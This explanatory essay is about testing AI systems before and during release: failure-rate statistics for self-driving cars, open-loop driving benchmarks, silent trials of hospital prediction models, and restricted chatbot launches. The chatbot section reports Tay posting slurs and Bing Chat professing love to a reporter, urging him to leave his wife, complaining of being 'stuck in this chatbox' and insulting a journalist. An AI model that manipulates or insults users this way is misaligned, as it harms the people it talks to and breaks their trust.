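If analysts check 3,000 of the new model's decisions and find no serious errors, they can say with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in at most 0.1% of cases. For a bank with a million payments a day, that could still mean 1,000 serious errors a day. The upper limit is about 3/*n* when analysts check *n* decisions and find no serious errors, and rises to about 4.7/*n* if they find one.

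*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate of its self-driving cars is no higher, a company would need them to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

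This calculation is easier because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less serious events need much less driving. Police and insurers hear of about 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't show that a self-driving car is safe enough to release, at least in terms of deaths and injuries.

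Kalra and Paddock's calculation of 275 million miles applies to miles that a car drives by itself. A large shadow fleet covering 3 million miles a day would pass that total in about three months, but a person drives in shadow mode, so an absence of deaths is mostly evidence about the person's driving. The 3/*n* rule works for silent software only when a reviewer can recognise the failure in the output, as when the software fails to detect a pedestrian who is plainly visible in the recording.

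The rule also depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real logs. It assumes that cases are independent. If the 3,000 payments come from 30 customers who each bought nearly the same thing 100 times, the log may contain little more information than 30 cases, which would put the limit near 3/30, or 10%. The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every failure, and the limit doubles if they miss half.

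Evidence from shadow mode applies only to the conditions in which it was collected. A log from July doesn't cover icy roads. In principle, each significant change to the software also means collecting the evidence again from zero. Engineers can argue that an update affected only one part and that the old evidence still holds for the rest, but that argument depends on their knowledge of the software, not on the statistics.

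Even a well-supported failure rate does not fully describe a car's safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion of the RAND figures, Philip Koopman, who wrote *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, objects to comparing cars that drive in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. He also points out that a good overall rate can hide concentrated risks. A car that is safer on average might shift danger from its passengers to pedestrians, or drive in a way that people would call negligent in a human.

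### A silent system's mistakes have no consequences

When a driver steers well, software in shadow mode keeps receiving images from the middle of the lane. It might plan to steer slightly too far left each time, but the driver keeps the car centred, so the log shows a long series of tiny errors. If the software were in control, the same errors would add up until the car left the road.

Engineers call a test open-loop when the system's outputs have no effect on its next inputs, and closed-loop when they do. Shadow mode is open-loop testing with live data. For example, if a company runs a new chatbot silently beside an old one, the customer writes the second message in reply to the old chatbot's answer, and from then on the new chatbot is continuing a conversation it would never have had.

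Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how severe this problem can become for a system that imitates an expert. Suppose a drive has *T* steps, and the software makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step while the expert is driving. A shadow log measures this *ε*. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the software would make *εT* of them per drive on average.

In control of the car, though, one mistake can lead to a position that never occurs in the recordings, and there the software may keep making mistakes until the drive ends. A first mistake at step 1 then spoils all *T* steps, a first mistake at step 2 spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most:

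*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2

This grows with the square of the length of the drive, and Ross and Bagnell's general bound is of the same order, *εT*².

Suppose *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100. The error rate in the shadow log implies 0.1 mistakes per drive, but the sum above gives a worst case of about 5, and *εT*² is 10. About one drive in ten contains a mistake, and in the worst case the rest of that drive goes wrong, which is half its length on average. Doubling the length of the drive would make the worst-case number of mistakes about four times as large.

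Real systems usually do better than the worst case because they can recover. Software that always gets back on course within 5 steps would spend at most about 0.001 × 100 × 5 = 0.5 steps off course per drive. But a shadow log looks the same whether the software recovers in 5 steps or never, because the expert rarely puts the car in a position that requires recovery.

### Early tests of open-loop scores

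In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) used CARLA, a driving simulator, to test how well a model's errors on recorded drives predict its driving performance. They trained 45 neural networks to imitate an expert's steering. For each network, they calculated the mean squared error on recorded drives, which is the average squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's. Then they let the network steer through a simulated town it hadn't trained in and counted how many of 25 trips it completed.

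Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between error and completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two networks had the same error in the new town, 0.0066, yet one completed 4% of its trips there and the other 56%. Codevilla and colleagues examined another pair with similar errors and found that one crashed in every trial, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way, while the other finished most trips. Averaging the error over thousands of images can easily hide a one-second mistake in a turn.

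The correlation depended heavily on the choice of recordings. When Codevilla and colleagues added drives in which they had deliberately disturbed the expert's steering, it rose to 0.54. With images from two extra cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, it rose to 0.77. An image from a side camera resembles the view from a car that is heading the wrong way, so these recordings test whether the network would steer back.

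A cruder measure of error, which counted only whether the network chose left, right or straight on, also helped. It gave a correlation of 0.65, even with the single forward camera. The driving was all simulated, and the networks controlled only the steering.

Open-loop tests are more reliable for parts of the system that don't choose the car's path. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 object detectors, the components that locate other cars and people, and found that every standard accuracy measure correlated strongly with how well a car drove using the detector. A carmaker could therefore learn much more from running a detector silently than from running steering software silently.

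### Predicting closed-loop driving in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried to predict closed-loop driving from recordings, without having to run it, and some of the reported correlations are much higher than Codevilla's. But they come from different simulators and sets of models, so a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

The older measures were less reliable on harder roads. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of a driving model in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They compared open-loop errors with the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and broken traffic rules. The left-right-straight measure, which had done best in 2018 with a single camera, had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score. Another 2018 measure,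 which counts errors that are large relative to the expert's steering angle, had a correlation of 0.56.

Distance from the expert's path is a poor measure of danger. A car that merges left when the expert went straight may have the same error as one that merges right, even if there is a lorry on the right. Most recorded driving is also uneventful, so easy moments dominate the average error.

Aich and colleagues therefore gave more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the model several times on the same input, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and checking how much the answers varied. The weighted error correlated with the driving score at 0.69, which was 0.08 higher than any earlier measure they tried. When they instead estimated uncertainty by comparing several separate models, the correlation rose to 0.80. They tuned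 the weights in their formula, so it may do less well on another team's models.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that addresses the missing consequences. The driving software makes a four-second plan from a real recorded moment, and a simple simulation works out where the car would end up. Cao and colleagues had already generated artificial camera views from many positions around the place the human driver reached, up to 2 metres to either side and at various distances along the road. The software plans again from those views, and the views closest to where its first plan led count the most. The final score multiplies the results of the two rounds.

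The second round tests recovery, which ordinary recordings leave out. The views already exist, so nobody has to simulate a drive step by step. Across 83 driving programs, the two-round score had a correlation of 0.89 with the results of closed-loop simulation. A single round reached 0.83, while distance from the human's path had almost no correlation, so most of the gain over older measures came from scoring collisions, progress and comfort instead of distance. However, the closed-loop runs lasted only eight seconds, which leaves little time for errors to build up. The programs also received accurate data on their surroundings, so the result applies to planning, not to interpreting camera images.

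The highest number comes from the smallest sample, in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper collected published results for driving systems that had been tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM is a benchmark based on recordings. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes NAVSIM's first version as open-loop because the software plans only once and the recorded traffic doesn't react. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA with 220 short routes.

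For each recorded scene, NAVSIM's score is:

*NC* × *DAC* × (5*TTC* + 2*C* + 5*EP*)/12

*NC* measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its own fault, *DAC* whether it stays on the drivable area, *TTC* whether it keeps a safe time gap, *C* comfort and *EP* progress. A value of 1 is perfect. Leaving the drivable area makes the whole score 0. A car that does everything else right but makes 20% less progress than it could scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or about 0.92.

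The rank correlation between this score and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90 across eight systems. The correlation for plain distance from the expert's path was too weak to be useful. The paper reports it as −0.36 across seven systems, although the figures in its table give about −0.14.

With only eight systems behind the 0.90 correlation, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The sample also includes both weak and very good systems, which are easy to tell apart. The correlation is only 0.6 among the five systems with the best NAVSIM scores, and an operator deciding on a release is more likely to be choosing between good candidates. Aich and colleagues also found a version of this score less reliable in CARLA than in the simpler simulation where earlier researchers had tested it.

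SafeDrive, one of the eight, shows that an open-loop score can miss problems that appear in closed-loop driving. It had the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, and came third on NAVSIM, but it was only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules behind these results.

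Even so, their more general argument is convincing. A car that is a little too slow for four seconds loses almost no points on NAVSIM, but over several minutes it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. Testing against recorded traffic also gives high scores to bad driving habits. A car that cuts in sharply seems safe because the car behind follows its recorded path and never has to brake, and a car that keeps its distance from everyone gets full marks although it might never find a gap at a busy junction.

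Comparisons within one family of models seem to work better. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from the self-driving company Waymo, found that open-loop errors and closed-loop failures fell along similar curves as the company trained its models with more computing power. The report suggests that open-loop performance can be a good stand-in for closed-loop performance. According to Wang and colleagues, this relationship does not hold between models of different designs. A shadow log is therefore more reliable for comparing this month's version of a company's software with last month's than for comparing products from two suppliers.

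Nearly all of these correlations measure how well results on recordings predict driving in a simulation, which may differ from driving on the road. Aich and colleagues also tried their measure on small robot vehicles, including a converted remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza. The measure predicted driving best in short staged scenes with traffic lights and moving toys, but on the longer outdoor routes, the ordinary unweighted error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better. They left tests with full-sized cars to future work.

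## Silent trials in hospitals, 2015 to 2026

Hospitals test new models much as carmakers do, with doctors and nurses in the driver's role. But the results of a silent trial are often easier to check than a carmaker's log of swerves the software would have made. If a silent model wrongly predicts an infection, a laboratory test can reveal the mistake, because the prediction doesn't affect whether the patient has the infection.

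### How a silent trial runs

Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that runs silent trials in pathology departments. Three institutions used it to test EAGLE, a model that predicts from an ordinary stained tissue slide whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The team first freezes the model. The software then searches the laboratory's records at regular intervals for eligible cases and sends the model any slides that earlier searches had not picked up. It stores each prediction with the model's version, and the treating staff never see the prediction. When outside information about the case arrives later, the software attaches it to the prediction.

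A silent trial tests the hospital's systems as well as the model. The search may miss an eligible patient, a slide may be unavailable, or the model's answer may arrive after the doctors have chosen a treatment. Old datasets can hide such problems because they include data that was entered after the model would have needed it.

Hospitals hide the predictions in different ways. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted how long heart patients would stay at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The model ran on 1,052 admissions over the first half of 2024, and clinicians couldn't see the results. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a program at Amsterdam UMC that writes its silent scores into the health record, where only researchers can see them. Each morning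 the program estimates the risk that each of the day's heart outpatients will die or need an unplanned admission within two years. Researchers testing that prediction have to wait two years for the last patient's outcome, unless they use an earlier event that tends to occur with it.

A chatbot's answers are harder to hide from clinicians, because somebody has to type the questions. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a trial at Singapore General Hospital in which five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions about each patient as usual before asking the chatbot and comparing its advice with their own. This order prevents the chatbot from influencing the decision about that patient, but a nurse may remember its answer when a similar patient comes in the following week.

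Before the trial starts, the team should fix the score at which the model would raise an alarm and how well the model must perform before the hospital lets it go live. Without a fixed performance threshold, a team that has worked on a model for two years and hoped for 90% can easily persuade itself that 84% is enough. The team may need to adjust the alarm threshold during the silent phase, but it then needs to check the adjusted version on new patients, because the best of twenty thresholds tried on one group of patients will have done well partly by luck.

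A system that passes a silent trial usually enters another restricted stage. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot in which people must approve what the system does. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes switching alarms on bed by bed or unit by unit, with rules for stopping. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* would suspend a live system whenever its required inputs are missing or its performance falls outside limits the hospital set beforehand.

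### A kidney model that flagged every patient

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a failure that a silent trial caught at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Their model was for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by urine not draining properly. Some cases resolve by themselves and others need surgery. To find out which, doctors typically repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radiation, needles and catheters. The model was meant to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys were obstructed. The study counted a kidney as obstructed if it eventually needed surgery.

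The developers had images of 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients. They trained the model on most of them and tested it on a random fifth. Its AUROC was 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of giving a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would have an AUROC of 0.5. They set the alarm threshold so that the model aimed to flag 90% of obstructed kidneys (a sensitivity of 90%), because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful.

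From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on 523 kidneys from new patients while the clinical team treated them as usual. The AUROC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% but its specificity (the share of unobstructed kidneys that it correctly left unflagged) was 0%.

Kwong and colleagues first suspected that the patient population had changed. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42%, compared with 36%). But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

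The main cause was the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and putting both through the same cropping and brightness steps hadn't removed the difference. When the team also saved the new images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.84. JPEG compression slightly alters an image, and the network had presumably come to depend on those alterations. The team then retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys.

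| Version that used only the images | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old data, random fifth | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, images saved as JPEGs | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The last row is the most reliable evidence for the repair, because the team had used the patients in the first silent trial to find the fault. The repair was less successful than the AUROC suggests. The model ranked kidneys as well as it ever had, but it still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed ones, compared with 31% in the original test, and only about one in five of its flags was correct.

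Doctors would probably have noticed fairly soon that a live model was flagging every child, but a model that had become a little worse, or worse for one group, would have been much harder to spot. Kwong and colleagues checked for this and report a sensitivity above 90% in every group they examined. Sensitivity was 100% for girls, but the second trial included only six obstructed kidneys from girls. A model that missed a third of such kidneys would still catch all six about one time in eleven.

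### Why silence helps measurement

The kidney study counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery. If surgeons had seen the model's scores and trusted them, a high score could have led them to operate, and the operation would then have counted as proof that the score was right. The surgeons didn't see the scores, so the scores couldn't influence the outcome used to evaluate them.

Acting on a model's outputs can also make a good model look bad. In an invented example, a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care, and misses another 10 who would also deteriorate. In a silent trial, 60% of its alarms are right and its sensitivity is 60/70, or 86%. If staff see the alarms and prevent 30 of the 60 deteriorations, only 30% of the same model's alarms appear right and its sensitivity appears to fall to 30/40, or 75%.

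A silent trial keeps predictions from influencing care, but staff still treat patients they are worried about. If the model correctly flags a patient whom a nurse also notices and rescues, the alarm will look false. A model may also score well without giving staff new information, by picking up their own suspicions, for instance from a blood test that a worried doctor has just ordered.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes recording when the model's score first crossed the alarm threshold and comparing that with when staff recognised the problem. If the alarm usually comes second, the model is of little use as a warning, however accurate it is. The comparison requires that the model has no influence on care, or that staff can't see its signals for some patients, because a visible alarm would lead staff to recognise the problem sooner.

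Hospitals meet the feedback problem again when they retrain a live model. Patients saved by the model's warnings appear in the records as having done well, so the new version may learn to rate similar patients as low-risk. Liley (2024) examines one remedy, a hold-out set of patients who never receive a score, so that developers can safely retrain on their outcomes. The hold-out set serves the same purpose as the counterfactual oracle's sealed answers, but the unscored patients might have benefited from a score.

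### How long the silence has to last

The 3/*n* rule applies to a log without failures. A hospital usually expects its model to miss some patients and wants to know how many. To estimate a sensitivity *Se* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the number of true cases needed is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *Se* × (1 − *Se*)/*d*²

With an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the trial needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1/0.0025, or about 138, patients who have the condition. Other patients don't count towards this number because sensitivity is measured only in patients with the condition. If 2% of patients have it, the trial needs about 6,900 patients in total. A hospital that sees 50 eligible patients a day reaches that total in 138 days, or about four and a half months, and then waits for the last outcomes.

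Halving the margin of error from 5 points to 2.5 requires four times as many cases, which take about a year and a half to collect. For a condition one-tenth as common, even the 5-point margin takes nearly four years.

The same trial estimates specificity very well, since about 6,760 of the patients don't have the condition. Specificity affects the staff's workload. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the model flags about 124 of the 138 patients who have the condition and 676 of those who don't. That is about six alarms a day, of which roughly one is correct. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists expected alarm frequency among the core results of a silent phase, and staff can decide whether they could handle six a day before anyone receives an alarm.

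The first Toronto trial had 136 obstructed kidneys, almost exactly the target. But they came from only 45 patients, some of whom had several scans, and the study treated each scan as independent, so its real precision is lower than 136 independent cases would give. Many studies of medical AI never calculate a sample size. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of commercial products that analyse eye images and found sample-size calculations in 22% of them.

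A good result can also go out of date. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months after release and found that their behaviour changed even though nobody had altered the models or their thresholds.

### What 75 silent trials measured

In February 2026, *Nature Health* published *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. The reviewers searched for studies from 2015 to 2025, found 891 articles and kept 75, which Campanella and colleagues say cover 16 countries. The true number of silent trials is probably higher, since the reviewers found that researchers use many different names for them and hospitals don't publish everything they test.

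The studies overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUROC, precision and recall. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians established about the patient at the time, and those that did varied widely in thoroughness. This weakens the accuracy figures, because they depend on the records being correct. Diagnostic codes, for example, identify only about 68% of the hospital admissions caused by certain side effects of cancer immunotherapy, according to *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A silent trial that relied on those codes would count many correct alarms as false.

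The review also found relatively little about the people who would use the systems or be subject to them. In the Toronto study, a partial exception, researchers discussed the model with the clinical team and surveyed 44 patients and families, 68% of whom supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with their doctor. The questionnaire was small and unvalidated, but the hospital learned from it what it would have to explain.

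No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet, but an international group called Project CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) wants to write them. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that a silent trial can test much more than accuracy, including whether a model treats local groups of patients fairly, how it fits into the working day and where to set its risk thresholds. They also want hospitals to involve patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes McCradden as saying "we would like to see silent trials become a mandatory part" of adopting medical AI. McCradden leads Project CANAIRI and co-wrote both the review and the Toronto study.

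Her main argument is that a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another. The Toronto model's failure supports this, since it happened in the hospital whose own researchers had developed the model. Small hospitals would struggle to follow a universal rule, though. Kwong and colleagues list what a silent trial needs, including enough patients, people who understand AI, data storage and a senior clinician who can raise money. A hospital with five eligible patients a day would take almost four years to reach 6,900 patients. If a mandate came before the guidelines, hospitals could also satisfy it by reporting little more than an AUROC, as most of the 75 studies did.

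### From silent to live

A silent trial can't show whether staff will heed the model, ignore it or trust it too much, because they never see its output. Much went wrong after the silent phase of a project on missed MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's model, which was trained on 38,141 appointments to predict which patients wouldn't turn up. Its AUROC was a modest 0.65 on held-out historical data.

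The model then ran silently for 13 months on 5,882 appointments, and its AUROC fell to 0.61, partly because the appointments had changed. Prostate scans had become more common. Staff also left the reason for an appointment blank much less often, and a blank reason had been one of the model's best predictors.

The hospital began using the model anyway in March 2023. On some days over nine months, a scheduling coordinator phoned a random selection of the patients whom the model rated as high-risk, three to five working days before their scans. The rest, along with all high-risk patients on other days, formed a control group. Of the 274 patients in the call group, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of the 460 in the control group.

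Patients who answered the phone missed fewer appointments (18.4%) than those who didn't (26.7%), but this may be because people who answer calls from a hospital are more reliable. The same pattern would be expected if the calls had no effect, with reliable and unreliable patients averaging out to the control group's rate. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of a few percentage points, and it measured attendance, not treatment. The 13-month silent phase gave no indication of this result because it tested only the prediction, not the effect of the calls.

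Over-trust in a model is harder to detect than the model's failures. Doctors who usually agree with a model may be relying on it sensibly or may have stopped thinking for themselves, and the rate of agreement looks the same either way. Gallifant and colleagues report one of the few studies of this problem. Their system uses a language model to find side effects of immunotherapy in patients' notes and grade their severity. It first ran silently for three months on 884 notes. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72 for current side effects, compared with 0.92 for detecting them in an earlier test on old notes.

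The researchers then asked 17 research staff to review 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without. The system's help cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242. It also raised agreement among staff on how severe current side effects were from between 0.22 and 0.51 to between 0.82 and 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The accuracy of their severity grades barely changed, as eight people graded more accurately with help and six less accurately. Staff got more notes completely right with help, but that improvement was only just statistically significant. One plausible explanation for the mixed result is that staff converged on the system's answers, including its wrong ones.

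Hospitals can study such effects in live care too, but comparisons without random assignment easily mislead. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Deaths in hospital were 18.7% lower among patients when staff confirmed the alarm within three hours. But staff probably respond faster on well-staffed shifts and to patients who are more clearly infected, so the alarms may not have caused the difference.

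### When a silent model flags a patient in danger

A silent model may rate a patient as very likely to have sepsis when nobody on the ward has noticed anything. If the model is right, an hour's delay could matter, but the hospital has arranged for nobody to read the warning.

*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about AI and skin cancer, contains an argument for showing clinicians the system's warnings during a silent trial. If clinicians must act in their patients' interests, they have at least a presumptive duty to use the most accurate information available. The patient may not know that a warning exists, and so can't ask for it. If the patient dies, the hospital also has to decide what to tell the family. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes the legal duty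 of British healthcare organisations to be open after a patient comes to harm. Even if that duty didn't cover a warning that nobody had read, many families would want to hear about it.

The argument for silence is that nobody knows whether the model's information is accurate until the trial has tested it. If doctors in Toronto had acted on the first version, they would have treated every swollen kidney as a case for surgery. Even the much better model in the sample-size example raises five false alarms for each correct one, and each false alarm could lead to needless tests or drugs. Patients in a silent trial receive the same care they would have received without the model. If researchers step in whenever an alarm looks serious, they also change the outcomes of the patients who matter most to the measurement.

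Both arguments depend on how much the hospital knows about the model, which changes during the trial. On the first day, the hospital has little reason to trust an alarm, but after 100 true cases with few misses, it is much harder to argue that no one knows whether the model works. A hospital can plan for this by reviewing the results at set points and ending the silent period early if the model clearly meets the release threshold.

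Some hospitals might prefer to store the predictions unopened until the trial ends so that no researcher has to see an alarm and say nothing, but the hospital would still be choosing not to look. It could instead ask a doctor outside the treating team to check the most extreme alarms against the patient's record, and to call the ward only if the record also gives cause for concern. The researchers would then have to mark those patients in the analysis.

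Withholding an output that looks useful can also be the only way to learn whether it is. The Zurich hospital had a control group because it did not phone 460 high-risk patients. If it had phoned them all because a reminder seemed obviously helpful, the coordinator might still be making calls that barely increase attendance.

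## Public chatbots and models launched with limited outputs, 2016 to 2026

A company launching a public chatbot can restrict it by limiting things such as the subjects it covers, the length of a conversation or the group of people who may use it. It can't hide the chatbot's outputs from users, as a hospital can hide a model's predictions from everyone who treats the patient, because people use the chatbot to get answers.

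### Tay and the narrower launches after it

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with few limits on what it could post. Tay began using a racial slur and calling feminism a "cancer", and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

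Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that five days later, staff testing the bot accidentally released it on Twitter again, and it posted about drugs. The copy being tested evidently still had permission to post to the real account. If Microsoft had withheld that permission during testing, the public would not have seen the posts.

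Google was more cautious with its language model LaMDA. In 2022 it let the public try the model through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which confined LaMDA to a few set tasks. This restriction resembles the oracle's fixed list of answers but is much looser. Designers can't read every possible answer in advance, but they can test a set task far more thoroughly than open conversation. But what they learn applies only to the tasks they test.

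OpenAI restricted GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind the first ChatGPT, by setting conditions on the businesses that built on it. According to Shevlane, the model stayed on OpenAI's servers, and outside developers needed approval for their applications, which had to meet safety standards. OpenAI had commercial reasons for this, but it also feared that people would use an openly released model to mass-produce disinformation.

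Shevlane separates controls built into a system from controls on who may use it and for what. A developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients. Vetting is easier to change later, but it depends on customers being honest about their plans. Google's image-recognition service used both kinds of control. Its facial recognition worked only on a set of celebrities, and Google limited who could use it.

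### Bing Chat's long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to a limited group of testers. The preview began with no limit on conversation length or daily chats, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

Within about a week, reporters had published some strange transcripts. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, chatted with the bot for two hours. It wrote that it loved him and tried to convince him to leave his wife, according to Mollman's *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (2023). At another point it produced a complaint about being "stuck in this chatbox", which Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) quotes. The bot also repeatedly insulted Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press and ended by comparing him to Hitler,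 Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*.

In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft reported that the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into an unintended tone in conversations of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suggested that this happened because a very long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The post also reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up". An overall figure like that gives almost no information about a failure that occurs only in rare, very long conversations.

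On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited testers of Bing chat to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft justified the cap with its own usage data, which showed that the vast majority of testers found what they wanted within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn, the tester had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation from the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes a reply.

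Testers complained, and Microsoft soon began to raise the cap. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reports that the first increase came five days after the cap began. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) reports that the limit was 8 turns in early March and that Microsoft had to correct an accidental return to 6. Digital Trends (2023) and OnMSFT (2023) reported the next two increases, gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reported the one after that, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported the increase in June.

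| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch, early February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| Five days later | 6 | 60 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| Late March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft explained these increases only briefly in public. On 7 March Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of the service, wrote that the limit of 8 "seems to be holding up fine". The next day a colleague cited the engineers' steady progress. Neither gave an error rate or said what result would have stopped the next increase.

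### What a turn limit prevents and what it hides

A cap of 5 turns per conversation prevents failures that take 15 turns to appear. Both causes Microsoft suggested depend on text building up in the context, and clearing the context removes that text. Lampson's rule against memory between calls works similarly. A tester with turns left that day can start another conversation, but the model no longer has the earlier text in its context.

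Microsoft also reported trouble in the first week with questions that need very recent data, such as live sports scores. A turn limit doesn't prevent these errors, because the chatbot can give a wrong score in its first reply.

The cap also stops the operator from seeing whether long conversations have improved. Suppose people hold a million conversations a day, of which 990,000 last 4 turns and 10,000 last 25 turns, which is 50 messages if questions and replies both count. The 1% share of long conversations is Microsoft's figure, and all the other numbers here are invented. Suppose also that the chance of a disturbing reply is one in a million at each of the first 14 turns and one in a thousand at each later turn.

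Without a cap, the short conversations produce about 4 disturbing replies a day. The long ones produce about 10,000 × 11 × 0.001 = 110, nearly all of them after turn 14. A cap of 5 turns cuts the total from about 114 to 4, whether or not the engineers have repaired the model.

Raising the cap gradually restores this evidence, but only for the turns that each increase adds. Microsoft had seen the problem in conversations of 15 or more questions, and the cap didn't reach 15 until 13 March, 24 days after Microsoft introduced it. When Parakhin reported that 8 turns were working fine, conversations were still shorter than that. The earlier increases could have revealed a fault that began sooner than expected, but they couldn't show that engineers had fixed the known one.

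A better test would have kept the cap for most users and lifted it for a small group who knew about the problem. In the invented example, 1,000 conversations of 25 turns would produce about 11 disturbing replies if the fault were still there. If they produced none, the engineers would have good reason to think they had fixed the fault.

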